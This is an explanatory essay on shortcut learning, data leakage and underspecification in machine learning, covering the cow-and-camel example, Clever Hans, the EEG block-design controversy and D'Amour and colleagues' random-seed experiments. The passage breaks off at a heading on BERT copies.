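# Why good training data does not guarantee that a machine-learning model has learned the right thing

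## What data quality covers and what a model takes from data

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. One such model sorts photographs into cows and camels. Its developers collect a large set of pictures and label every one correctly, but most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The finished model does well on these pictures but misses an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because the rule it learned was roughly "green landscape means cow, beige landscape means camel". Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training examples but isn't what its developers wanted it to recognise.

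*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the cow-and-camel story as a thought experiment. The story has a little real evidence behind it. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows how a commercial image-labelling service labelled three photographs of cows, and the service did poorly when the cow was on a beach. The same paper has better evidence from twenty camera traps, which are automatic wildlife cameras that each stay in one spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures. A classifier got 19.06% of new pictures wrong at locations it had trained on and 41.04% wrong at locations it had not. Backgrounds may not explain the whole gap, because new locations can also differ in light and in the animals' distance from the camera.

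Those systems are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) covers 18 variants of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions, and describes such models as still vulnerable to background cues. In one example, a model identified a water ouzel, a river bird, by the surrounding water. In another, a model mistook a jaguar for a cheetah based on the animal rather than the scenery, so not every mistake comes from the background. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models that answer questions about pictures may also continue to rely on the background when the object is absent or ambiguous.

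### How training works

The cow classifier was trained by supervised learning, in which every case (here a photograph) comes with a label (here "cow" or "camel"). The model is a mathematical function $f_\theta$ that turns a case $x$ into a prediction. Its parameters $\theta$ are adjustable numbers that start out random, and training changes them until the predictions agree with the labels.

For this the developers need a measure of disagreement, the loss. The simplest loss counts wrong answers. A count moves in jumps, though, and usually gives no hint about which way to nudge a parameter, so developers normally replace it with something smoother. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, in which the penalty for a case is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that puts 0.9 on "cow" for a picture of a cow incurs a penalty of 0.11,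 and one that puts 0.5 on it incurs 0.69. The loss for the whole training set of $N$ cases is the average penalty:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of case $x_i$ and $\ell$ is the penalty. Gradient descent then lowers the average. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

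Before training, the developers also set some cases aside, generally at random. They use these held-out cases to test for overfitting, where a model memorises its training cases and is useless on anything else. Because the held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases, this is a same-source test, known in the technical literature as an "i.i.d. test" (for "independent and identically distributed"). In the cow example, most of the held-out cows also stand on grass.

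The loss for each case is calculated only from the prediction and the label, so it does not depend on how the model arrived at the prediction. A model that puts 0.9 on "cow" because of the animal's shape has the same loss, 0.11, as a model that puts 0.9 on "cow" because of the grass. If the two models agree on every training case, their losses are identical, and something other than the loss must determine which one training produces.

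Arjovsky and colleagues are blunter: they hold that minimising training error makes a machine absorb every correlation in the data, useful or not. They also give a small calculation in which the variable one would want loses out although the data contain no mistakes. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$, and $Y$ a cause of $X_2$, so that $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict $Y$ from the other two. The linear rule with the smallest squared error is

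$$\hat{Y}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

With $\sigma^2=10$ the weights are about 0.09 and 0.91. The rule relies almost entirely on $X_2$, a consequence of $Y$, because $X_2$ is a less noisy predictor of $Y$ than $X_1$ is. This is the best linear rule for these data. But if something later disturbs $X_2$ (one of the paper's examples sets it to a million), the predictions become absurd, while the simpler rule $\hat{Y}=X_1$ is unaffected.

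### What people check when they check data

Data quality is how accurate, complete, consistent, representative and balanced a data set is for its purpose. It matters a good deal to how well a model performs. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) tested fifteen common algorithms on data sets deliberately damaged along six dimensions of quality. Its findings agree with an earlier study of data cleaning, in which fixing missing values and wrong labels was more likely to help a classifier than fixing inconsistencies and duplicates. The journal version, *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025), opens with the same warning that incomplete or erroneous training data can produce unreliable models.

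The first requirement of data quality is correct labels. Budach and colleagues give the example of an angry dog labeled "wolf". A model trained on enough such examples learns that angry dogs are wolves. Budach and colleagues also cite an estimate that on average 3.3% of the labels in a group of real test sets were wrong.

The data-management association DAMA defines completeness as "the degree to which all required data values are present". When an age is missing and the column holds a filler value such as −1, a model may treat that value as a real age. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), sixteen of the practitioners mention data sets with missing values. Consistency means using the same name for the same thing. If a column contains "New York", "NYC" and "NY", a model may treat one city as three.

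Coverage is whether the cases include the conditions in which people will use the model. For example, training data with good coverage for a cattle classifier would include calves. Balance concerns the number of cases in each class or group. Because the loss is an average, a small group contributes little to it, so a model can reach a low loss while doing badly on that group. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, mention face recognition systems with high error rates for faces from minority groups.

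The six measures that Budach and colleagues define each have a best value of 1. Label accuracy for a classifier, for instance, is $1-\text{mismatches}/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases. A table with one row for each of 500 cow photographs and 500 camel photographs scores 1 on all six measures if every label is right, no value is missing or misspelled, and no row appears twice. It still does if the background column has "green" for every cow and "beige" for every camel, because none of the measures compares a column with the label.

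Such a table has no cows on beaches, which is partly a failure of coverage. But developers check coverage against a list that somebody drew up (breeds, countries, seasons), and they add background colour only once somebody suspects that it matters. A perfectly representative sample wouldn't remove the pattern either, because grazing cows do stand mostly on grass. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many shortcuts come from natural relationships of this kind.

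"Clean data" can therefore mean two different things. The first is data without recording errors or unfair imbalance between groups. Developers can check for these, at some expense, by counting the missing values, having a second person label a sample, and tallying the cases in each group. The second is data without any incidental pattern that predicts the answer, which is a far stronger requirement. Developers can look for a pattern that somebody has already named, such as the green background, but it's much less clear how to look for all the others. Geirhos and colleagues mention image patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye and decision rules that depend on a single pixel. They argue that making a data set larger by some orders of magnitude doesn't remove the opportunities for a model to rely on such patterns. A good score on the usual quality measures doesn't show that data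 are clean in this stronger sense, and whether anyone can produce such data is an empirical question.

### Stars, moons and the definition of a shortcut

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network (three fully connected layers) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters broke the link between position and object, its accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape.

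Shape was the intended feature here, meaning the property of the input that the designers want the model to use. Position was a shortcut, meaning a pattern other than the intended feature that predicts the answer in the training data but can fail elsewhere. Using a shortcut differs from overfitting because a model that uses a shortcut passes a test on held-out cases from the same source, while an overfitted model fails it.

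The pictures themselves don't show that shape is the correct basis. *Shortcuts*, a plainer account in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, describes position and shape as equally valid solutions under the training set-up. The original paper adds that counting white pixels would also work, because the moons are smaller. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging, so someone who wanted a position detector would call the same network a success.

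Researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three in use. Some researchers, like Geirhos and colleagues, define it as a feature that works on data from the same source as the training data but fails when the data change. Others define it as any feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a third group as a feature that a tiny, deliberate change to the input can break.

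*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) counts a feature as spurious only if, during training, it carries information about the answer that the intended feature lacks, and carries none in later use. By that definition, position is not spurious in the stars-and-moons data, because shape already determines the answer and position adds no information. The network relied on position anyway, which seems a good reason to prefer the looser definition. Looseness also has a drawback. Li and colleagues prove that if an intended feature exists, any imperfect classifier has some shortcut relative to it, but their definition is so broad that the classifier's own output will usually count as one. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether data without incidental patterns are possible.

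### Clever Hans and the maze rats

Psychologists met this problem long before neural networks existed. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and a veterinarian, examined the performance and concluded in September 1904 that it involved no tricks.

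The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then brought in questioners other than the owner, von Osten, used blinders to control whether the horse could see the questioner, and varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans could answer strangers, which ruled out fraud by von Osten. But he was right 50 times out of 56 when he could see the questioner and 2 times out of 35 when he couldn't, and he needed a questioner who knew the answer. Pfungst noticed that people unknowingly grew tense as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed at the last one, which gave the horse a signal to stop. He never managed to make Hans give wrong answers reliably by acting out the signals himself, so the evidence for the exact cue is weaker than the evidence that Hans depended on seeing someone who knew the answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*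 (2026) uses "Clever Hans effect" for models that reach high accuracy without a valid way of solving the task.

A more recent but less well sourced story concerns rats in a laboratory at the University of Oxford. They found their way through a complex maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This puzzled the researchers, because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the researchers controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart. Geirhos and colleagues heard the story from Nicholas Rawlins in conversation in the early 1990s, and he confirmed it by email in 2019. They give no figures, so it is best treated as an anecdote.

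More tests of the original kind would not have revealed how either animal was getting its answers. Hans would have kept answering sums for people who knew the answers, and the rats would have kept choosing the right walls. The commission of 1904 looked for cheating and correctly found none. In both inquiries, the investigators succeeded by suspecting a second source for the answer and removing it without changing the task. Blinders did not make the sums harder, so a horse that could do arithmetic would still have answered correctly, and a rat that could see the colours would still have chosen the right wall without the smell.

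## When the order of the cases gives away the answer

Clever Hans got his answers from the people around him, but a learner can also get them from the order in which the cases arrive, even when every case is correct. An example comes from digital evolution, in which a computer scores a population of programs on a task, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected results from experiments in this field.

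Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were evolving small neural networks to control simulated creatures. They were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys what a network learned before. Each creature encountered a set of objects several times, and was rewarded for eating the edible ones and punished for eating the poisonous ones. In every generation, the experimenters chose at random which objects were poisonous, so evolution couldn't build the answers into the networks and each creature had to learn them during its own life.

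The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, so they could hardly have been telling the objects apart. But the experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, and the networks had evolved to treat each object as the opposite of the last one.

It's easy to work out how good this rule is. On a list of ten edible and ten poisonous items in strict alternation, it is right at all nineteen steps after the first. The first step is a guess, because there is no earlier outcome to reverse, so the average score is 19.5 out of 20. Now shuffle the same twenty items, and suppose the last one was edible. Nine edible and ten poisonous items remain in the other nineteen places, so the next item is poisonous, as the rule predicts, with probability 10/19, or about 0.53. The same holds with the roles swapped. The expected score is now

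$$\tfrac{1}{2}+19\times\tfrac{10}{19}=10.5$$

out of 20, half a point better than guessing. (Even that half point exists only because the list is finite, so that each edible item leaves one fewer for later.) The two lists contain the same items with the same correct labels, and they score the same on every measure of data quality described earlier.

All three experimenters helped write the collection, so their account is first-hand, but it includes no figures. They report that randomising the order solved the problem.

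*The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (Baxter, 2025, first published in 1992) describes an earlier and better documented case. Baxter evolved tiny networks that were supposed to learn any of the four possible rules for turning one yes-or-no input into one yes-or-no output. In his first runs, he taught the rules, and the examples of each rule, in the same order every time. The resulting networks learned correctly under exactly those conditions and failed when he varied them even slightly. He then gave each network five tests per generation, with a random order and a random amount of training in each. Four out of five runs now produced a network that learned under all 7,680 combinations of conditions that he tried. In a typical run, though, the best network scored perfectly on its own five tests several generations before any network learned under all the combinations.

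### How order gets into a single case

The food networks could use the order only because they kept track of the last outcome. Most classifiers have no such memory and take each case on its own, but the order in which cases were collected can still give away the answer if something about the measurements changes slowly during collection. Suppose a laboratory photographs all its healthy leaves in the morning and all its diseased leaves in the afternoon. The light differs between the two sets, so a classifier can predict the label from the light. Shuffling the finished photographs doesn't remove this clue, because the light is recorded in each one.

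Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is prone to this. Two recordings made close together in time resemble each other more than two made far apart, whatever the person is looking at, partly because the electrical potential of the skin drifts. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) write in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* that the EEG signal "encodes a clock".

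In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from less than half a second of EEG which of forty classes of object a person was looking at. Six people each looked at 2,000 pictures, fifty from each class, for half a second per picture. The network was right on 82.9% of the test recordings, where guessing would give 2.5%. The best earlier result they cited was 29%, with no more than twelve classes.

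The labels were correct and the classes were equal in size. But the experimenters had shown all fifty pictures of a class in a single 25-second block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen before the next class. They then split the recordings from each block, on average putting forty into training, five into choosing the settings and five into the test. Each test recording therefore came from the same 25 seconds as dozens of training recordings with the same label.

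Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, give a formula for what can go wrong. Let $x$ be a recording, $y$ the class of the picture and $z$ the block. If the recording holds no information about the picture itself, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(y\mid z)\,p(z\mid x)$$

The factor $p(z\mid x)$ depends on how well the recording identifies its block, and $p(y\mid z)$ depends on how well the block identifies the class. In Spampinato and colleagues' design, each block contains only one class, so $p(y\mid z)$ is always 0 or 1. A network that recognises the block can therefore get the class right without any other information.

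### Taking the order away

In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues at Purdue University tested whether this had happened. They began with the recordings that Spampinato and colleagues had released. Their 2018 preprint, *Training on the test set?*, gives the detailed figures. The released program scored 93.7%, somewhat above the published result, and a different kind of network scored 97.4%. The program still scored 92.9% when its input was a single reading from each electrode, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen. A brain's response to a picture unfolds over time, so one reading at a random moment should contain very little of it.

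They then made new recordings of six people viewing the same pictures, once in blocks and once with the classes intermixed at random. For the one participant in the preprint, two of the five classifiers scored 100% on the block recordings. On the intermixed recordings, all five scored at chance, between 0.7% and 2.7%. The published version reports the same broad pattern for all six people.

Another way to separate the block from the class is to hold out whole blocks, so that no test recording has close neighbours in the training set. This is awkward with the original data because each person saw each class in only one block, so removing that block from training would remove the class too. Li and colleagues therefore trained on five people and tested on the sixth, and the scores fell to between 1.8% and 4.2%. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because brains and scalps differ from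 person to person and a classifier could fail on a new person for that reason alone.

Their own recordings allow a cleaner test, because one participant went through the block experiment three times, twice with the classes in the same order and once in a different order. The researchers trained classifiers on one run and tested them on another. When the two runs had different orders, accuracy was at chance. When they had the same order, accuracy fell steeply but stayed above chance unless the researchers filtered the slow drift out of the signal. So the classifiers relied partly on how long the experiment had been running. Recording the test data in a separate session is therefore not enough if the classes appear in the same order, as they did in another study that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

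The last test used the intermixed recordings, in which each block of fifty contained a random assortment of classes. Li and colleagues gave all the recordings in a block the same arbitrary label, a different one for each block, so the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. If the classifiers had relied on the brain's response to the pictures, they should have failed. For the preprint's participant, two of them scored 99.8% and 100%, and the network of Spampinato and colleagues scored 76.7%. When the researchers filtered out the slow frequencies, most classifiers dropped to chance or not far above it, but one network still scored 47.7%.

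The original publication described a filter that blocks everything below 14 cycles per second (14 Hz), which would have removed most of the drift. The original researchers told the Purdue group by email that this was a misprint and that they had not applied the filter. When the Purdue group ran the released program on the original data with such a filter, accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%.

### The reply and the later evidence

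In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, the original team (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020) concede that slow drift had inflated the 82.9% accuracy. When they filtered the same recordings properly, the original network reached 21.8% at best, and a newer one reached 48.8%, still almost twenty times chance. They argue that the remaining accuracy comes from the brain's response to the pictures.

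Palazzo and colleagues blame the Purdue results on how the Purdue data were recorded. Spampinato and colleagues had split their experiment into sessions of about four minutes with rests between them, and used an eye tracker to check that people were looking at the screen. Li and colleagues ran the whole experiment in one session of more than 23 minutes and reported neither breaks nor eye tracking. Palazzo and colleagues think that the participants stopped paying attention, so the signal contained little except drift. They also object that Li and colleagues analysed each person separately. Drift differs from person to person, so it should be less useful to a classifier trained on everyone's data together.

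These objections are reasonable, and the team has some data to support them. Between blocks, participants had looked at a blank screen for ten seconds. If a classifier can identify the class from timing alone, it should assign these blank recordings to the class shown just before or just after. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, because either answer counts as correct, and the four networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%. The team also made its own intermixed recordings, in sessions of 11.5 minutes, and repeated the experiment with arbitrary block labels. The scores were only 5.1% to 11.4%.

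However, one network got 19.6% of the arbitrary labels right with a filter like the one Li and colleagues had used and each person's data analysed separately. Palazzo and colleagues take chance to be 2.5% in this test. It may be 5%, since a thousand pictures in blocks of fifty make only twenty blocks, but 19.6% is well above either figure. Palazzo and colleagues' recordings do seem to contain some of this drift, though less than the Purdue ones.

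On the Purdue recordings, one network averaged 53.4% when the labels were the true classes of a block experiment and 53.3% when they were arbitrary block labels. This match seems to count against Palazzo and colleagues, because it is what one would expect if the network was recognising blocks in both cases and the pictures contributed nothing. They find this comparison the most suspicious and take it as a sign that something was wrong with the Purdue data, since they found no such match in their own. If the network was recognising blocks, the Purdue recordings can't show whether a better experiment would find a real signal, but they do show that a block design can produce a high score without one.

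A bigger difficulty is that every network scored at chance, from 2.1% to 3.0%, when Palazzo and colleagues used the true labels on their own intermixed recordings. They suggest that intermixing the classes suppresses the brain's response to the pictures. That may be true, but then the 48.8% score appears only in recordings where class and time go together, and it is hard to separate the two in those recordings.

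Ahmed and colleagues, from the same Purdue group, looked for a real signal with much more data. One man viewed 40,000 pictures, 1,000 from each class, in random order over ten sessions. Each picture appeared for two seconds, followed by a one-second pause, because he had found the original pace difficult and tedious in a pilot run. His average response to a picture appearing was clear in all 100 runs, so he was evidently watching. The best classifier reached 5.1%, reliably above the 2.5% expected by chance. The EEG therefore contains some information about the class, but the accuracy is far below 48.8%. The original study's network got 2.2%. The result doesn't fully answer the complaint about tired participants, since it comes from one person and each run lasted twenty minutes, while Palazzo and colleagues recommend blocks of five to seven.

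Xu and colleagues avoided the question of attention by recording from watermelons. They put an EEG cap on each of ten watermelons for more than an hour, cut the recordings into forty blocks as if the watermelons had been looking at pictures, and trained a simple network on them. The network identified the supposed class 88.8% of the time. With recordings of people who had been listening to speech and had seen none of the pictures, the accuracy was 69.8%. The researchers also trained an image generator on the watermelon data, and it produced pictures of the right kind far more often than chance.

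They also imitated the designs of two other well-known data sets, one on emotions and one on which of two speakers a listener is attending to. In these designs, several blocks share a label, so one can hold out whole blocks without losing a class. The table gives the accuracy on the watermelon recordings.

| Imitated task | Blocks shared between training and test | Whole blocks held out | Chance |
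|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 88.7% | 24.7% | 25% |
| Attended speaker | 82.7% | 50.0% | 50% |

The human recordings behaved in much the same way, except that the attention task stayed at 59.3% with whole blocks held out.

Xu and colleagues obtained high accuracy from the block alone in every frequency band they tried. They also cite earlier work in which some brain rhythms remained similar over several hundred seconds of rest, much longer than a 25-second block. Both results bear directly on the defence by Palazzo and colleagues, who hold that the resemblance between neighbouring recordings lasts for seconds and lies mostly in the low frequencies, so their 48.8% accuracy, which came from 55 to 95 Hz, should be unaffected by it.

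The other test was similar to the blank-screen test but had a different result. Xu and colleagues left six randomly chosen blocks out of training, and the network assigned about 79% of the watermelon recordings from those blocks, and 78% of the human recordings, to a class from a neighbouring block. These are not the recordings that Spampinato and colleagues made, so the size of the effect in the original data is still uncertain. But a filter clearly does not guarantee protection against it. The 82.9% is therefore no evidence that a network can read object classes from the brain, and the 48.8% is weak evidence until somebody gets a comparable figure when the order doesn't give away the class.

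The problem spread beyond one publication because other researchers built image generators and more classifiers on the same recordings. Li and colleagues looked through 122 recent EEG papers and found problems of this kind in a significant fraction of them. Xu and colleagues add that many EEG studies, including several on decoding images, don't depend on the effect.

*Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a review of such errors, classifies the case as leakage caused by the way the experimenters collected the data. Leakage is information about the answer that is present in training or testing but will be absent in real use. Here, someone using the model to read a new person's EEG would not have forty labelled recordings from the same half-minute.

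### Record numbers

Sometimes a case's origin is much easier to see because a column in the data reveals it. In the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, the task was to detect breast cancer from suspicious regions that software had marked on X-ray images. Every patient had an identification number, which should have been arbitrary. The winning team, from IBM Research, noticed that the number alone predicted cancer well. Patients with numbers in one range had cancer far more often than patients in the other ranges.

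Most likely, the organisers had combined patients from several sources, each with its own range of patient numbers and its own share of cancer cases. A number could then identify the patient correctly and still help a model predict the diagnosis. The test patients came from the same mixture, so using the number also improved a model's score in the competition. At a new hospital with its own numbering, using it would not help and could make the predictions worse.

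Developers can delete such a column once they notice it, unlike the drift in an EEG. Even then, the images could still show where a patient came from if, for example, the sources used different X-ray machines.

### The order in which training uses the cases

In all these examples, the order left a clue that a model could use, whether in its memory, in the recording or in a column of the table. The order in which the training program works through the cases can also affect the result, even though the model never receives this order as an input. It does so by changing the sequence of adjustments to the model's parameters.

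The order of the cases doesn't matter in plain gradient descent, because each adjustment is based on the average loss over the whole training set. Computing that average over millions of cases is slow, so developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each case or small batch. If the batch is a random sample, its adjustment points in the right direction on average. But if the data are sorted, with all the cows before all the camels, a batch contains only one class. Thousands of adjustments in a row then push the model towards "cow", followed by thousands that push it towards "camel".

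A model with a single parameter is enough to show the effect. Let $b$ be the model's estimate of the probability that an animal is a cow, and suppose it ignores the picture altogether. After each case the program makes the adjustment

$$b\leftarrow b+0.2\,(y-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. This is a gradient step on the squared error. The training set has ten cows and ten camels, so the best value is 0.5, and let $b$ start there. Ten cows in a row raise it to 0.95, and the ten camels that follow lower it to 0.10. With the camels first, it ends at 0.90. If cows and camels alternate, starting with a cow, it ends at about 0.45, and the average over all possible shuffles is exactly 0.5. The twenty cases are the same every time.

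Going through the sorted data again doesn't help, because each pass ends with the same ten camels and leaves $b$ near 0.10. The latest cases have the most influence, and the effect of earlier ones fades. This is a simple form of the catastrophic forgetting that Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune set out to study. Smaller steps do help. With a step of 0.01 instead of 0.2, $b$ ends at 0.495 in the sorted order. Because order can affect the result, developers routinely shuffle the training cases, usually before every pass.

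Such shuffling does not remove the clues described earlier. If EEG recordings were made in forty blocks, each recording still carries the drift of its own block, whatever order the program presents them in. To break that link, the experimenters have to randomise the order before recording. Shuffling whole cases also leaves a fixed order inside each case unchanged, as when every biography in a synthetic set gives its facts in the same sequence.

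The one-parameter model has a single best value, so small enough steps bring it close to that value whatever order the cases come in. A large neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data about equally well. Early adjustments can influence which of these it ends up with, and later ones don't necessarily undo the difference. Reordering the cases alone can therefore change the finished model, and two random shuffles of the same data will usually produce somewhat different networks.

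## How one data set can fit several different rules

Two shuffles of the same data can produce different networks because more than one rule usually fits the data. For example, suppose a program describes each animal photograph by three yes/no features: whether the animal has a hump, whether the ground is sandy, and whether the picture is upright. Three features give $2^3=8$ possible inputs. In the training set, every camel has a hump and stands on sand, every cow has no hump and stands on grass, and both animals appear in upright and sideways pictures. Training therefore covers four of the eight inputs, all with correct labels.

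A rule assigns "cow" or "camel" to each of the eight inputs. The training set determines four of these labels and leaves the other four undetermined, so $2^4=16$ rules fit it perfectly. Four of them ignore the format of the picture: "camel if there is a hump", "camel if there is sand", "camel if there are both" and "camel if there is either". The other twelve use the format, such as "camel if there is a hump, or if there is sand in an upright picture". The hump rule and the sand rule agree on every training picture but disagree on all four inputs missing from the training set.

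Ten thousand more pictures from the same source would change nothing, because they would fall on the same four inputs. With $k$ yes/no features and $m$ different inputs in the training set, the number of rules that fit is

$$2^{\,2^k-m}$$

so what matters is how many different inputs the set contains, however many cases there are of each. With twenty features, a million different inputs would still leave 48,576 open. But one upright picture of a cow on sand would cut the sixteen rules to eight, and the sand rule would be among those it eliminates. It is a counterexample case, meaning a case in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer. If one picture in a thousand at the source is of this kind, developers need about a thousand pictures on average to get one. If the source has none, they can go on collecting for ever.

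### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s, shows that no learning method, however good, can find the right rule in general without assumptions about the problem. For any of the missing inputs, such as an upright picture of a humpless animal on sand, eight of the sixteen rules give the label "camel" and eight give "cow". If each rule is equally likely to be the true one, either answer is right half the time, so a neural network will average 50% on the missing inputs, the same as a coin toss. The theorem extends this to problems of any size. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every method does equally well on inputs that were not in the training data.

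A method that does better on real problems must therefore prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well, a preference called its inductive bias. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem may restrict machine learning very little in practice, because real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of data. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. A random labelling therefore almost certainly has no pattern worth learning. The labellings people care about usually have one, so a method that prefers simple rules can learn them.

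This seems right as a reply to anyone who takes the theorem to mean that learning is hopeless, but it doesn't help much with the camel example. The hump rule and the sand rule each use one feature, so they are about equally simple. In a real photograph, a network has to work out both features from the pixels. The colour of the ground is probably the simpler feature, so a preference for simplicity could favour the wrong rule.

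### Underspecification

Underspecification occurs when several different rules fit the training data and test data from the same source equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020; journal version 2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied how often this happens in practice. Unlike overfitting, underspecification doesn't show up in the ordinary test, because models that use quite different rules all pass it.

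D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from problems in which the shortcut improves the score. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious patch of skin with surgical ink before photographing it. The ink records the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the picture, so the most accurate rule has to use the ink. One would expect every well-trained model to have that defect. When the problem is underspecified, the intended rule scores as well as the shortcut, so a model can give up the shortcut without losing accuracy. One of their case studies provides some preliminary evidence for this. Models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records relied, to varying degrees, on which blood tests the staff had ordered and when. A version trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test.

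Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D}$$

where $S$ of the $N$ people in the population can still catch the disease, $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person is infectious. At the beginning nearly everyone can catch it, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early data therefore reveal only this difference. With $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ it is 0.2 per day, and with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$ it is also 0.2 per day. The two early curves are practically the same. But if the equation is followed to the end, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second.

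D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model, so there was nothing wrong with the data or the form of the model. They fitted $\beta$ and $D$ by gradient descent, and the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$. Two of their fits matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

### The same training with a different seed

Nobody can list all the rules that fit the data for a large network, so D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, such as the starting parameters. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a bigger model already trained on another image collection, by repeating only its final stage of training with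 different random starts. Then they ran stress tests, which are designed to break a suspected shortcut while leaving the intended feature intact. Most of the tests used damaged versions of the ordinary test pictures. Another, ObjectNet, used photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points, in brackets.

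| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to its accuracy on damaged ones. But all the copies lost a lot of accuracy, about 56 points on average for pixelated pictures, and the differences between them were small by comparison, so the random seed explains only a little of the failure. The rest may still have been avoidable with the same training data. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only some of the rules that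 would fit the data, and fifty copies of one design may well share a weakness that another design would avoid.

Their main medical example is a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. The researchers trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. They tested the copies on a type of camera absent from the training data and measured the chance that each copy would rank a diseased eye above a healthy one. This chance varied more among the copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test. The new camera supplied only 287 test cases, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but the smaller sample would not easily explain the difference ($z=2.47$, one-sided $p=0.007$). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed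 on the new one. The same exercise with photographs of skin conditions was less convincing. Only one skin type showed more variation than chance would readily produce ($p=0.03$), and the researchers call that result exploratory.

Underspecification occurs in linear models as well as neural networks. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts a trait from a person's genes can use any one of them in place of the others. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants. The models did about equally well on British participants like those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, so picking the model that did best on the British test would have been a poor way to find one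 that worked for the non-British group.

### A hundred copies of BERT

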